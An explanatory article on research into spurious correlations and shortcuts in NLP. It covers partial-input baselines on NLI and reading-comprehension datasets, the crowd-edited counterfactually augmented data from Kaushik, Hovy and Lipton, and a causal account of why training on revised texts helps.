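# Counterfactually augmented data: the ACMI Lab's work on spurious correlations in language processing

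## What spurious correlations are, and how blanking out part of the input exposes them

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in a given dataset even though the feature has no bearing on the label. For example, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trained a linear classifier to tell favourable IMDb film reviews from unfavourable ones. "Horror" and "romantic" were among the words that most influenced its predictions, with "horror" counting towards a negative verdict and "romantic" towards a positive one. Neither word expresses an opinion of a film. Horror films in the sample presumably had worse reviews, and a classifier that learns from association alone cannot distinguish that link from the one between "dreadful" and a bad review.

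A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a spurious correlation. Not every spurious correlation leads to a shortcut, because a dataset can contain one that a given model never uses. An annotation artifact is a spurious correlation that comes from the habits of the people who wrote or labelled the dataset.

Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts because researchers usually score a model on a part of the dataset held back from training. This in-domain data contains the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a shortcut raises the score. Out-of-domain data comes from a different source, such as reviews of household appliances for a model trained on film reviews. There the correlation may vanish or reverse, and accuracy drops.

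Zachary Lipton's ACMI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University studied this problem in three papers led by Divyansh Kaushik. In 2018, Kaushik and Lipton showed that models could earn much of their score on popular reading tests when either the question or the passage was missing. In a 2020 paper with Eduard Hovy, they tried a remedy. They paid people to edit each training text just enough to flip its label, and trained models on both versions. The combined texts are called counterfactually augmented data. In the same paper, they proposed defining a spurious correlation as one due to a common cause. In 2021, the three, joined by Amrith Setlur, offered a causal explanation of why the edited texts help.

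### Half of the pair is enough

Papers closely related to the 2018 one studied natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). The Stanford dataset SNLI has about 550,000 such pairs. To create them, crowd workers read a premise taken from an image caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Their instructions gave the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed hypothesis, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the neutral one, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the contradiction.

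Two groups trained classifiers to label hypotheses without their premises, which should not be possible. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used an off-the-shelf text classifier that uses only words and word pairs, and it labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network, which labelled 69.0% correctly. Always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%.

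This is a partial-input baseline, a model trained and tested with part of the input removed or scrambled to see how much of the score depends on that part. The clues were ordinary writing habits. For contradictions, workers used "nobody", "no" or "sleeping" (which contradicts almost any activity), and also "cat", probably because so many of the captions were about dogs. For entailed sentences, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" or "instrument". Neutral hypotheses were longer and often added a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the worked example in the instructions prompted some of these habits, since it contains both "animals" and "outdoors". To find words that predict a label, Poliak and colleagues computed for each word *w* and label *l* the share of the word's occurrences that carry the label, p(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*). If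 a word's share is close to 1 for some label, the word alone is enough to predict that label.

Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten NLI datasets. On six, it beat a baseline that always predicts the most common label, and the relative gain was largest where people had written the hypotheses specifically for the dataset. On the other four, it did no better than the baseline. Having a language model write the examples does not help much either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI's own test data and 88% on pairs written by GPT-4, which suggests that GPT-4 reproduces the crowd workers' habits more consistently than they do.

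### Reading tests without the reading

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, took the same idea to datasets made up of a passage, a question and an answer. Hundreds of papers had competed on these benchmarks, and many of them never reported how a model fares with the question or the passage missing. The two chose five:

- bAbI, 20 small tasks generated from templates, with a vocabulary of only 150 words.
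- The Children's Book Test, where the passage is 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book and the question is the 21st with one word missing. The model picks the word from ten candidates. Separate parts cover named entities, common nouns, verbs and prepositions.
- CNN, where the question is a news article's highlight sentence with a name removed. Anonymous markers stand in for all names.
- Who-did-What, built from pairs of articles on the same events. The question is the first sentence of one article without a person's name, the passage is the other article, and the names stay readable.
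- SQuAD, over 100,000 questions written by crowd workers, each answered by marking a stretch of the passage.

To make passage-only data, they kept each passage with its answer and assigned the questions at random. To make question-only data, they randomized the passage. In some tasks the model has to pick its answer out of the passage, and an unrelated passage might not contain it. For those tasks they wrote passages of random gibberish with the candidate answers inserted at random places. SQuAD has no list of candidates, so they shuffled the answers to all the relevant questions and put random words between them.

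The researchers did not change the models' architectures. For bAbI and the Children's Book Test, they used a key-value memory network, which stores the passage as a table and looks up entries in three rounds. For CNN, Who-did-What and two parts of the Children's Book Test, they used the gated-attention reader, which refines its representation of each word over several passes through the text. For SQuAD, they used QANet; a combination of QANet models led the public ranking at the time.

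On bAbI, passage-only models did startlingly well. Kaushik and Lipton put the number of tasks with passage-only accuracy above 50% at 14 of 20 (13 are clearly above in their table, and task 14 stands at 50% after rounding). On tasks 2, 7, 13 and 20 accuracy passed 80%, and on task 20 it was 100%, the same as with the question. Task 18 leaned the other way: the question alone gave 91%, against 93% for the full input. The remaining results, in per cent, were these:

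| Dataset | Model | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book, named entities | Memory network | 35.0 | 29.1 | 24.1 |
| Children's Book, common nouns | Memory network | 37.6 | 32.4 | 24.4 |
| Children's Book, verbs | Memory network | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book, prepositions | Memory network | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| Children's Book, named entities | Gated-attention reader | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
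| Children's Book, common nouns | Gated-attention reader | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Who-did-What | Gated-attention reader | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | Gated-attention reader | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD (F1, word overlap with the right answer) | QANet | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The memory network did better on verbs and prepositions without the story than with it. This is less surprising given that the sentence around a missing preposition is usually enough to determine which one fits. On Who-did-What, a model that never saw the real question still picked the right person more than half the time, from an average of 3.5 candidates. Kaushik and Lipton suspected that it had memorized facts about particular people, which the anonymous markers in CNN prevent. They considered CNN the most carefully designed of the fill-in-the-blank datasets and called SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed".

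They also varied how much of the passage the model was given. With only the last of the 20 sentences, a memory network scored 22.8% on named entities, compared with 22.6% with the whole passage, and 37.9% on prepositions, compared with 34.1%. Accuracy fell from 48.8% to 45.0% on verbs and from 31.6% to 24.8% on common nouns. According to the paper's abstract, only the last sentence is needed for comparable accuracy, but this overstates the result for common nouns.

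### Reading a high score and a low one

Some of these near-ties come from a poor full model. A model given the question can always learn to ignore it, so removing the question should never help a well-trained model by much. Yet on bAbI task 3, the full model reached 39% and the passage-only model 60%, a 21-point gap that reflects how badly the full model had learned the task. The 60% still shows that the passages alone carry a good deal of the answer, but comparing it with 39% doesn't show how much the question helps. Tasks 13 and 20 are much better evidence that a model can do without the question, because full and passage-only accuracy are equal, at 94% on task 13 and 100% on task 20.

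The Children's Book Test has the same weakness. With the memory network, the question-only model trails the full-input model by 5 or 6 points on common nouns and named entities. With the gated-attention reader, which is about twice as accurate on the full input, the gap is 16.7 points on common nouns and 24.3 on named entities (the paper's table prints 17.5 for the latter, which does not match its own accuracies). The better reader evidently made more use of the story. The last-sentence experiment used only the memory network, which scored 22.6% on named entities where the gated-attention reader scored 74.9%, so it is weak evidence about what the dataset requires.

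Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, cite the favourable verdict on SQuAD as an example of reading too much into a baseline's failure, since a spurious pattern may appear only when both halves of the input are visible. To show this, they built a version of SNLI with a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. A with B meant entailment, A with F contradiction, A with D neutral, and so on for nine combinations, arranged so that every code word occurs equally often with all three labels. A model that sees only one sentence can do no better than chance, while a model that sees both can label every example correctly without understanding either one.

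Real data contain milder versions. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. In one case the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". With that word, the model correctly answered "contradiction". A camera doesn't rule out crying, but children in captions tend to smile at cameras. For reading tests, Sugawara, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, removed information other than the whole question or passage, such as word order. When they shuffled the words within each sentence of the passage, a strong model kept 78.5% of its score on average across ten datasets, including a later version of SQuAD. So a dataset can pass the question-only and passage-only tests and still require little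 knowledge of grammar.

A baseline that succeeds on partial input proves that a cue exists, but not that models trained on the full input use it. The early papers tended to treat the two as the same. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. Three leading models of the time scored 92 to 93% on the easy examples and 69 to 73% on the hard ones, and the researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts. However, the hard examples may be more difficult for reasons unrelated to artifacts.

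In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether NLI models ignore the premise. They took examples that a partial-input model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that a different label applied. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong. RoBERTa, a standard language model of the period, trained on ordinary SNLI data, got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% for the sixth, neutral to entailment. Its average over all six was about 73%, well below its 91% on the normal test set. "They don't" in the title is therefore too strong. The model mostly used the premise, but the artifacts, or something else about the edited pairs, still lowered its accuracy.

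The answer also varies by dataset. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced the premise with one from a random other example, which almost always makes neutral the right label, and counted how often a model changed its earlier prediction. Models trained on MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied sources, did so in only 47 to 82% of cases. The figure was 97% or more on the smaller NLI dataset RTE and just as high on SQuAD 2.0, even though one part of the input predicts the answer fairly well there too. A strong partial-input baseline is therefore a reason to run this kind of test, but it can't replace the test. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the same logic to language models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong. It moves one cue in the record of the run and leaves the error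 where it was, so any change in the model's verdict must come from the cue.

Kaushik and Lipton recommended that new datasets come with question-only and passage-only results, and that papers proposing a new model report them too. Otherwise, a model said to be better at matching questions to passages may just be better at classifying passages. They also wanted tests of how much of the passage a model needs, and they warned about fill-in-the-blank datasets, which a program can generate and others can adopt before anyone has read many of the items. They doubted that researchers have much incentive to follow this advice. They speculated, without offering data, that a dataset paper is more likely to be accepted if it omits baselines that make the dataset look bad, and that reviewers who want novel architectures may prefer a good story to an experiment that tests simpler versions of the architecture.

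### The same test on current models

In 2018 researchers trained a new model on the data with part of the input removed, so whatever it learned came largely from the dataset. Today they mostly prompt a model that has already been trained on a great deal of other text, which makes a high score harder to interpret. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer options from three benchmarks without the questions. All scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options.

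In the reasoning they wrote before answering, models sometimes chose on shallow grounds, such as picking the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts about the options or inferred what the question was. On ARC, when models guessed at the question, their guess matched the real one 83% of the time if they then answered correctly and 9% of the time if they answered wrongly. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, and the benchmark may have leaked into the training data. Still, reconstructing an exam question from its options takes some knowledge of the subject. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an item as flawed only if models can answer it from the options without recovering the question.

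Image benchmarks have fared worse. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, put the questions of six benchmarks to four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, leaving out the images without saying so. The models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy on average, and often described the missing images in detail. That figure includes lucky guesses, so it somewhat overstates the problem. A second experiment, closer to the 2018 method, gives stronger evidence. The team trained a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, and on held-out questions it beat both the leading models and the radiologists, who had the X-rays.

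Prompting a model without the images and training one without them can give opposite impressions of the same benchmark. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that GPT-4o answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a college-level image benchmark, without seeing the image. Yet training a blind model, one given no visual input, on MMMU's text adds little. This suggests that the correct answers come more from background knowledge than from patterns in the writing. On VSI-Bench, which is built from templates, the same training raised a blind model's score by 17.9 points.

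Some newer benchmarks are hard to answer when part of the input is blanked out. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote 522 questions about what a picture or video implies, and asked for free-form answers so that models couldn't exploit the answer options. People scored 93.1%. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. Without them, it answered only four questions correctly on all three attempts, and most of its correct answers were to questions with two possible answers.

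## How people revised texts to flip their labels, and what training on the revisions changed

Partial-input baselines can show that a cue exists, but not why a model shouldn't use it. Kaushik and colleagues started from that question. Supervised training rewards a model for using any informative feature, and standard statistical learning theory gives no grounds for calling the word "horror" spurious and "dreadful" genuine. Similarly, in image recognition, researchers agree that "the beach is not what makes a seagull a seagull", yet they struggle to say exactly why a network should ignore the beach.

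Kaushik and colleagues drew on the theory of causation to define a correlation as spurious if it is due to confounding, such as a common cause of the feature and the label, rather than a direct or indirect effect of one on the other. This definition suggests testing a factor by changing it, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the label still applies. A scathing review of a horror film would still be scathing if the film were a western, but it might not be if "dreadful" became "wonderful".

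They borrowed the philosophy of causation without its "mathematical machinery". In the abstract of a 2022 talk, Lipton wrote that the work borrows from causality "gesturally". Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) supplied some of the missing mathematics in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let *Z* be something that should not affect the prediction, such as a film's genre, and let *X*(*z*) be the review as it would have read if the genre had been *z* and everything else had stayed the same. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor *f* counterfactually invariant if *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for any two genres *z* and *z*′, meaning that changing the genre never changes the predictor's output.

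Veitch and colleagues also point out that selection, as well as confounding, can link genre and verdict. Confounding would link them if fans of romantic comedies gave all films higher scores than horror fans do. But suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many. Horror then predicts good reviews because of the review cutoff. The 2020 definition mentions only confounding, but the test of changing the factor catches both.

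Words that affect a label without determining it are harder to classify. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use the NLI hypothesis "The differential will not grow", which contradicts a premise about the differential compounding over time. Removing "not" removes the contradiction, so by the intervention test negation is a genuine cause of the label. Yet models rely on negation too much, because SNLI's writers often used it to produce contradictions. Joshi and colleagues therefore measure a feature's probability of necessity and its probability of sufficiency. The first is the chance that changing the feature would change the label. The second is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name scores low on both, while negation is often necessary and rarely sufficient.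 They define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, so spuriousness is a matter of degree.

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) examined a proposal to define spurious correlations purely statistically, without reference to causes. It counts every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, on the grounds that context can always reverse a word's effect. "Pizza" and "amazing" would then have the same status in "the pizza was amazing", although replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the label unchanged and replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. In Eisenstein's toy grammar, all the words are uncorrelated with the labels only under very special conditions, including that exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contain a negation. Eisenstein argues that because almost every word correlates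 with some label, identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the language and the task.

Few researchers have adopted the causal definition. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) analysed 287 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts and found that only 12 framed the problem causally. The most common criterion, used in 126 papers, was whether a correlation carries over to new data.

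### The editing task

Kaushik and colleagues paid people to reverse the verdicts of reviews by rewriting them, because this takes more knowledge of language than swapping words from a list. Earlier researchers had written programs that swap "he" and "she" to balance the genders in training data. Others had asked annotators to highlight a text's rationale, the words that decide its label. Highlighting takes less effort than rewriting, but it was unclear how to use the highlights to train a neural network, in which features are not neatly separated.

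The researchers recruited editors on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and accepted only US residents with at least 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 97%. Each editor saw a text, its label and a target label, and was told to revise the text so that the target label described it accurately, keep it coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. The last instruction connects the task to the causal test, because editors who follow it change only what bears on the label.

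For the film reviews, the researchers excluded the longest fifth of the IMDb dataset, drew 2,500 reviews from the rest of its training half, and had two editors revise each one. Over four weeks, the researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, mostly because the revision had not changed the review's verdict or was spam. For 60 reviews, neither revision was acceptable. They picked one revision at random for each of the other 2,440 and divided the pairs of original and revised reviews into 1,707 for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing.

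Some edits were tiny. In a review that described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave 3 stars out of 10, the editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and 3 to 8. Other edits relied on tone. One editor made praise of a film's "deep" and "realistic" view sarcastic by putting the two words in quotation marks and adding "who are they kidding?"

For NLI, the researchers drew 2,500 pairs from SNLI. In one task, editors kept the premise and rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, and in another they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise. With the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", an editor turned the entailed hypothesis "Students are indoors" into "Students are on the soccer field", a contradiction. An editor revising a premise changed "an elderly woman" to "an elderly person", so that it no longer entailed "There is an elderly woman in a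 crowd" and the label became neutral. Three other workers checked every pair, and the researchers decided the cases on which the three disagreed. They kept an original pair only if it had valid revisions of both sentences for both new labels. This removed about 9% of the data and left 2,266 original pairs and 9,064 revisions, four for each pair.

The editors earned $0.65 per revision and the checkers $0.15 per check. The whole study cost $10,778.14. In pilot runs, revising a review took about five minutes and revising an NLI sentence about four, so editors earned roughly $7.80 an hour for reviews and $9.75 an hour for NLI sentences.

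Two editors of the same review mostly changed different words. Kaushik and colleagues found that, of the positions changed by at least one editor, only 25.5% were changed by both. This share fell from 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words to 16.2% for those of more than 300. Evidently a review's verdict can be reversed in many ways, and any single edit changes only some of the words that express it.

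### Why pairing weakens a cue

Suppose "horror" occurs in 30 positive and 70 negative original reviews (the numbers are invented). Editors can reverse a review's verdict without removing the word, so it occurs in 70 positive and 30 negative revised reviews. The combined data then has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews containing "horror", so p(positive | "horror") = 100/200 = 1/2. The same happens with any original numbers, as long as editors keep the word. "Horror" on its own then gives a classifier no information, and its weight falls towards zero. "Dreadful" keeps its weight because editors remove it when they make a negative review positive.

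In this example, the link between "horror" and the verdict disappears only when the original and revised reviews are combined, because the word predicts a positive verdict in the revised reviews as strongly as it predicts a negative one in the originals.

"Horror", "romantic" and about two dozen other seemingly irrelevant words stopped being predictive once the linear classifier trained on both original and revised reviews. Kaushik and colleagues explain that editors never changed these words. That can't be true of all of them, because the list includes "even", one of the ten words editors most often removed from negative reviews.

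The cancelling also affects opinions that the editor left unchanged. Such an opinion appears once with each label, so its weight falls along with that of "horror". Given how little two editors agreed, this probably happened often.

### Results on film reviews

The researchers trained five kinds of classifier. The support vector machine (SVM) and naive Bayes are simple models that use only word frequencies. The Bi-LSTM is a small neural network that processes a text in both directions and learns from the reviews alone. The ELMo-based network and BERT start from models already trained on large amounts of other text. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three of the classifiers on the original and revised test reviews.

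| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
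| 19,000 original, 1,700 revised | 87.8 | 76.2 | 88.7 | 79.5 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

The SVM trained on original reviews did no better than chance on revised ones. BERT's accuracy fell by only about five points, perhaps because its pretraining text did not contain the same spurious patterns. When trained on both kinds of review, every model did well on both tests. Adding more original reviews was a poor substitute for adding revised ones. With 19,000 originals, the SVM reached only 60.9% on revised reviews, and adding the 1,700 revisions raised its accuracy to 76.2%. Naive Bayes stayed below 50% even with the revisions, possibly because most of the 19,000 originals had no revised version to cancel their spurious correlations.

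Kaushik and colleagues expected training on a mix of original and revised reviews to slightly reduce accuracy on ordinary reviews. Compared with training on 3,400 original reviews, training on a mix of the same size lowered the SVM's accuracy by 1.4 points and BERT's by 1.7, but raised the accuracy of the other three models by 1.1 to 3.7 points.

The high scores on revised reviews should be discounted somewhat, because the training and test revisions came from the same editing process. The SVM trained on revisions classified 91.2% of the revised test reviews correctly, whereas the one trained on originals classified only 80.0% of the original test reviews correctly. Revised reviews are apparently easier to classify once a model has trained on some, perhaps because editors drew on a small set of phrases. "Great", "best" and "amazing" are among the words they inserted most often. The researchers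 also worried that a model might learn to recognize revised reviews and treat them differently, so they trained BERT to tell revised reviews from originals. It was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which shows that the edits leave traces a model could use.

An independent test supports the view that models rely on spurious patterns, but it doesn't show that training on revised texts helps. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had language researchers, not crowd workers, make small edits that reversed the sentiment of 488 IMDb reviews. BERT, trained on ordinary reviews, scored 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the edited versions. People scored 94.3% and 93.9% on samples of the two, so the edited reviews were hardly more difficult. Gardner and colleagues deliberately didn't train the models on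 such edits, which could have introduced simple patterns of their own. They also caution that such a test can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a model has learned the task, because no one can write every possible variant of a review.

Tests on unrevised texts give better evidence that training on the revisions helps. Kaushik and colleagues tested the models on Amazon reviews of six kinds of product, tweets and Yelp reviews. Each cell shows accuracy after training on 1,700 originals with their revisions, then accuracy after training on 3,400 originals.

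| Test data | SVM | Naive Bayes | ELMo | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 77.1 / 74.7 | 82.6 / 66.9 | 78.4 / 79.1 | 82.7 / 65.9 | 85.1 / 80.0 |
| Twitter | 66.5 / 61.2 | 73.9 / 64.6 | 70.0 / 69.5 | 68.7 / 55.3 | 82.9 / 79.3 |
| Yelp | 87.6 / 81.8 | 89.6 / 77.5 | 87.2 / 82.0 | 86.2 / 78.0 | 89.4 / 85.3 |

Models trained on the mixture did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was ELMo on Amazon, which did worse by 0.7 points, and ELMo's gain on Twitter was just as small. BERT gained 4 or 5 points, while the Bi-LSTM gained 8 to 17. These gains can't come directly from recognizing the editors' style, because nobody had edited the test data.

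However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pairing each original with its revision. The researchers reported no out-of-domain results for models trained on revisions alone, or on originals mixed with revisions of different reviews. Part of the gain could therefore come from the revisions containing more explicit opinions. The researchers also didn't report how the models trained on 19,000 originals did on these datasets, which would have been a useful comparison because IMDb users supply the star ratings for free.

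In another experiment, the researchers tested how well models could predict the verdict from the words that editors left alone. They deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews, trained models on the rest, and tested them on complete originals. The SVM reached 57.8% accuracy, naive Bayes 59.1% and the Bi-LSTM 60.2%, while ELMo and BERT were at chance. Kaushik and colleagues reasoned that the remaining text is compatible with either verdict, so accuracy above 50% points to a spurious correlation. But some of that text may well have been genuine opinion that the editor didn't need to change. The near-chance results are also hard to interpret, because the models were trained on texts with gaps and tested on texts without them.

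### Results on sentence pairs

For NLI, the researchers tested BERT on original pairs, on pairs with a revised premise and on pairs with a revised hypothesis.

| Training pairs | Original | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,300 with revised premise | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 with revised hypothesis | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
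| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Revised premises are the hardest test for a model trained on ordinary data, because any cue in the unchanged hypothesis now points to the wrong answer. After training on the small original set, BERT scored 39.7% on them, slightly better than the 34.6% from always choosing the most common label. Training on half a million original pairs raised its score to 54.3%, but training on only 8,300 pairs, a mix of original and revised, raised it to 64.6%.

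The advantage is mostly confined to that test. On revised hypotheses, the model trained on the mixture scored only 3.5 points higher than one trained on the same number of originals, and a model trained on the full SNLI training set did better than either. On original pairs, the mixture-trained model scored 4.3 points lower than one trained on 8,300 originals, a larger drop than for any of the sentiment models.

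Training on the mixture also made it much harder for a model to predict the label without the premise. A Bi-LSTM given only the hypotheses labelled 69.0% of the original test pairs correctly after training on all of SNLI, but 44.0% after training on the mixture. It reached 60.2% after training on 8,300 original pairs, so about 16 points of the drop are due to the revisions rather than the smaller amount of data. The revisions have this effect because each original hypothesis occurs three times in the mixture, once with each label, so the model can't learn to associate it with any one label.

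Even so, 44.0% is well above the 34.7% from always guessing the most common label. Since the original hypotheses are perfectly balanced across labels, the remaining cue most likely comes from the revised ones, each of which occurs with only one label. The people who revised them seem to have shared the habits of SNLI's original writers. "No" is among the ten words they most often inserted to create a contradiction, and the hypothesis-only model trained on all of SNLI correctly labelled 53.2% of the pairs with revised hypotheses.

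Kaushik and colleagues blamed the original data instead, because accuracy fell to 32.4% when they trained the model on revisions alone. But without the original pairs, each original hypothesis occurs only with the two labels it did not have at first. That pushes the model away from the usual cues and could easily offset the cues the editors added.

The edits seem to have left fewer obvious traces in the NLI data than in the reviews. When BERT had to tell original pairs from revised ones, it scored within about three points of what it would get by always answering "revised". The researchers showed that their NLI models depended less on the hypothesis alone, but they never tested the models on data from another source, so they didn't establish whether the models got better at inference on unfamiliar text. When others later ran that test, models trained on revised pairs did no better than models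 trained on ordinary ones.

The revised pairs have stayed in use longer as test data than as training data. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) used a language model to translate them into several languages, then used the translations to test models trained on machine-written counterfactual examples.

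## The causal explanation of why revised texts help, and the noise experiments that test it

Pairing each review with a revised version removes the correlation between "horror" and the verdict. This doesn't explain why a model would use "horror" at all when "dreadful" is a better predictor, or why ignoring "horror" should help on Yelp reviews. In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2021) studied both questions using a two-feature model small enough to solve by hand.

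### A model with two features

In this model, a confounder *z* influences two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, but only *x*₁ affects the label *y*. For a film review, *x*₁ could be the strength of the praise, *x*₂ the amount of romance in the film, and *z* the studio that made it. Each variable is a multiple of its cause plus independent, normally distributed variation *u*:

- *x*₁ = *bz* + *u*₁
- *x*₂ = *cz* + *u*₂
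- *y* = *ax*₁ + *u*₃

A linear regression predicts *y* from the two features, using the weights β₁ and β₂ that minimize the average squared error. If *x*₁ is measured exactly, the weights are β₁ = *a* and β₂ = 0, because *x*₂, although correlated with *y*, doesn't improve the prediction once *x*₁ is known. Confounding alone therefore doesn't make this regression rely on *x*₂, even though confounding is all that the 2020 definition of a spurious correlation requires.

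The result changes if the regression receives *x*₁ with measurement noise. Let *V*₀, *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the variances of *z*, *u*₁ and *u*₂, let *N* be the variance of the noise, and let *D* = *V*₀(*b*²*V*₂ + *c*²*V*₁) + *V*₁*V*₂. The weights are then:

- β₁ = *aD* / (*D* + *N*(*c*²*V*₀ + *V*₂))
- β₂ = *abcV*₀*N* / (*D* + *N*(*c*²*V*₀ + *V*₂))

As *N* grows, β₁ shrinks towards zero and β₂ moves away from zero towards a fixed value. The second feature is now useful because it carries information about *z*, and so about the true value of *x*₁.

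The calculation in the table, which is not from the paper, sets *a*, *b*, *c*, all three *V*s and the variance of *u*₃ to 1. The last two columns give the average squared error on new data, first with the same link between *z* and *x*₂ as in training, then with the link reversed (*c* = −1). The new data has noise of variance 1 on *x*₁, except in the first row, where it has none.

| Training data | Weight on *x*₁ | Weight on *x*₂ | Error, same link | Error, reversed link |
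|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise of variance 1 on *x*₁ | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.60 | 1.92 |
| Noise of variance 2 on *x*₁ | 0.43 | 0.29 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Noise of variance 1 on both features | 0.625 | 0.125 | 1.61 | 1.80 |
| Noise of variance 1 on *x*₁, with *x*₁ independent of *z* | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The last row corresponds to counterfactually augmented data. An editor gives each review a second value of *x*₁ to fit the opposite label but leaves *x*₂ unchanged, so the two are no longer correlated across the pairs. In the table, *x*₁ keeps its original variance but no longer depends on *z*, so *x*₂ gets no weight. Compared with the ordinary fit in the second row, the error is slightly higher on familiar data (1.67 against 1.60) and clearly lower when the link reverses (1.67 against 1.92). BERT's results on reviews in the 2020 paper followed the same pattern,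 with a small loss in-domain and a larger gain out-of-domain.

How well this explains the behaviour of language models depends on two assumptions. The first is that text contains something like measurement noise, even though a computer never misreads a word. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents a feature such as praise imperfectly, and that this has much the same effect as noise. That is plausible, since sarcasm is harder to detect than the word "horror", but they don't measure it.

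The other assumption is that the link between *x*₁ and *y* holds in new data, while the link between *z* and *x*₂ may not. The researchers argue that "excellent" expresses approval whether it describes a film or a toaster, whereas the relation between genre and quality can easily change. Eisenstein similarly argues that how often people use certain words together varies between sources, but what the words mean is usually stable.

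### Does the text cause the label, or the label the text?

In the model above, the text causes the label, as when an annotator reads a review and decides whether it is positive. But a reviewer may have an opinion before writing, and then the opinion causes the words. Under this "anticausal" interpretation, *y* is the writer's sentiment and produces *x*₁, while another hidden attribute, such as genre, produces *x*₂. The confounder links the sentiment to the other attribute.

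A regression now relies on *x*₂ even without measurement noise. With all coefficients and variances equal to 1, the weights are 0.625 and 0.125. The words are an imperfect sign of the opinion, so anything correlated with the opinion helps to predict it. The anticausal reading is therefore easier to defend as an account of shortcuts, because it doesn't need the analogy with measurement noise.

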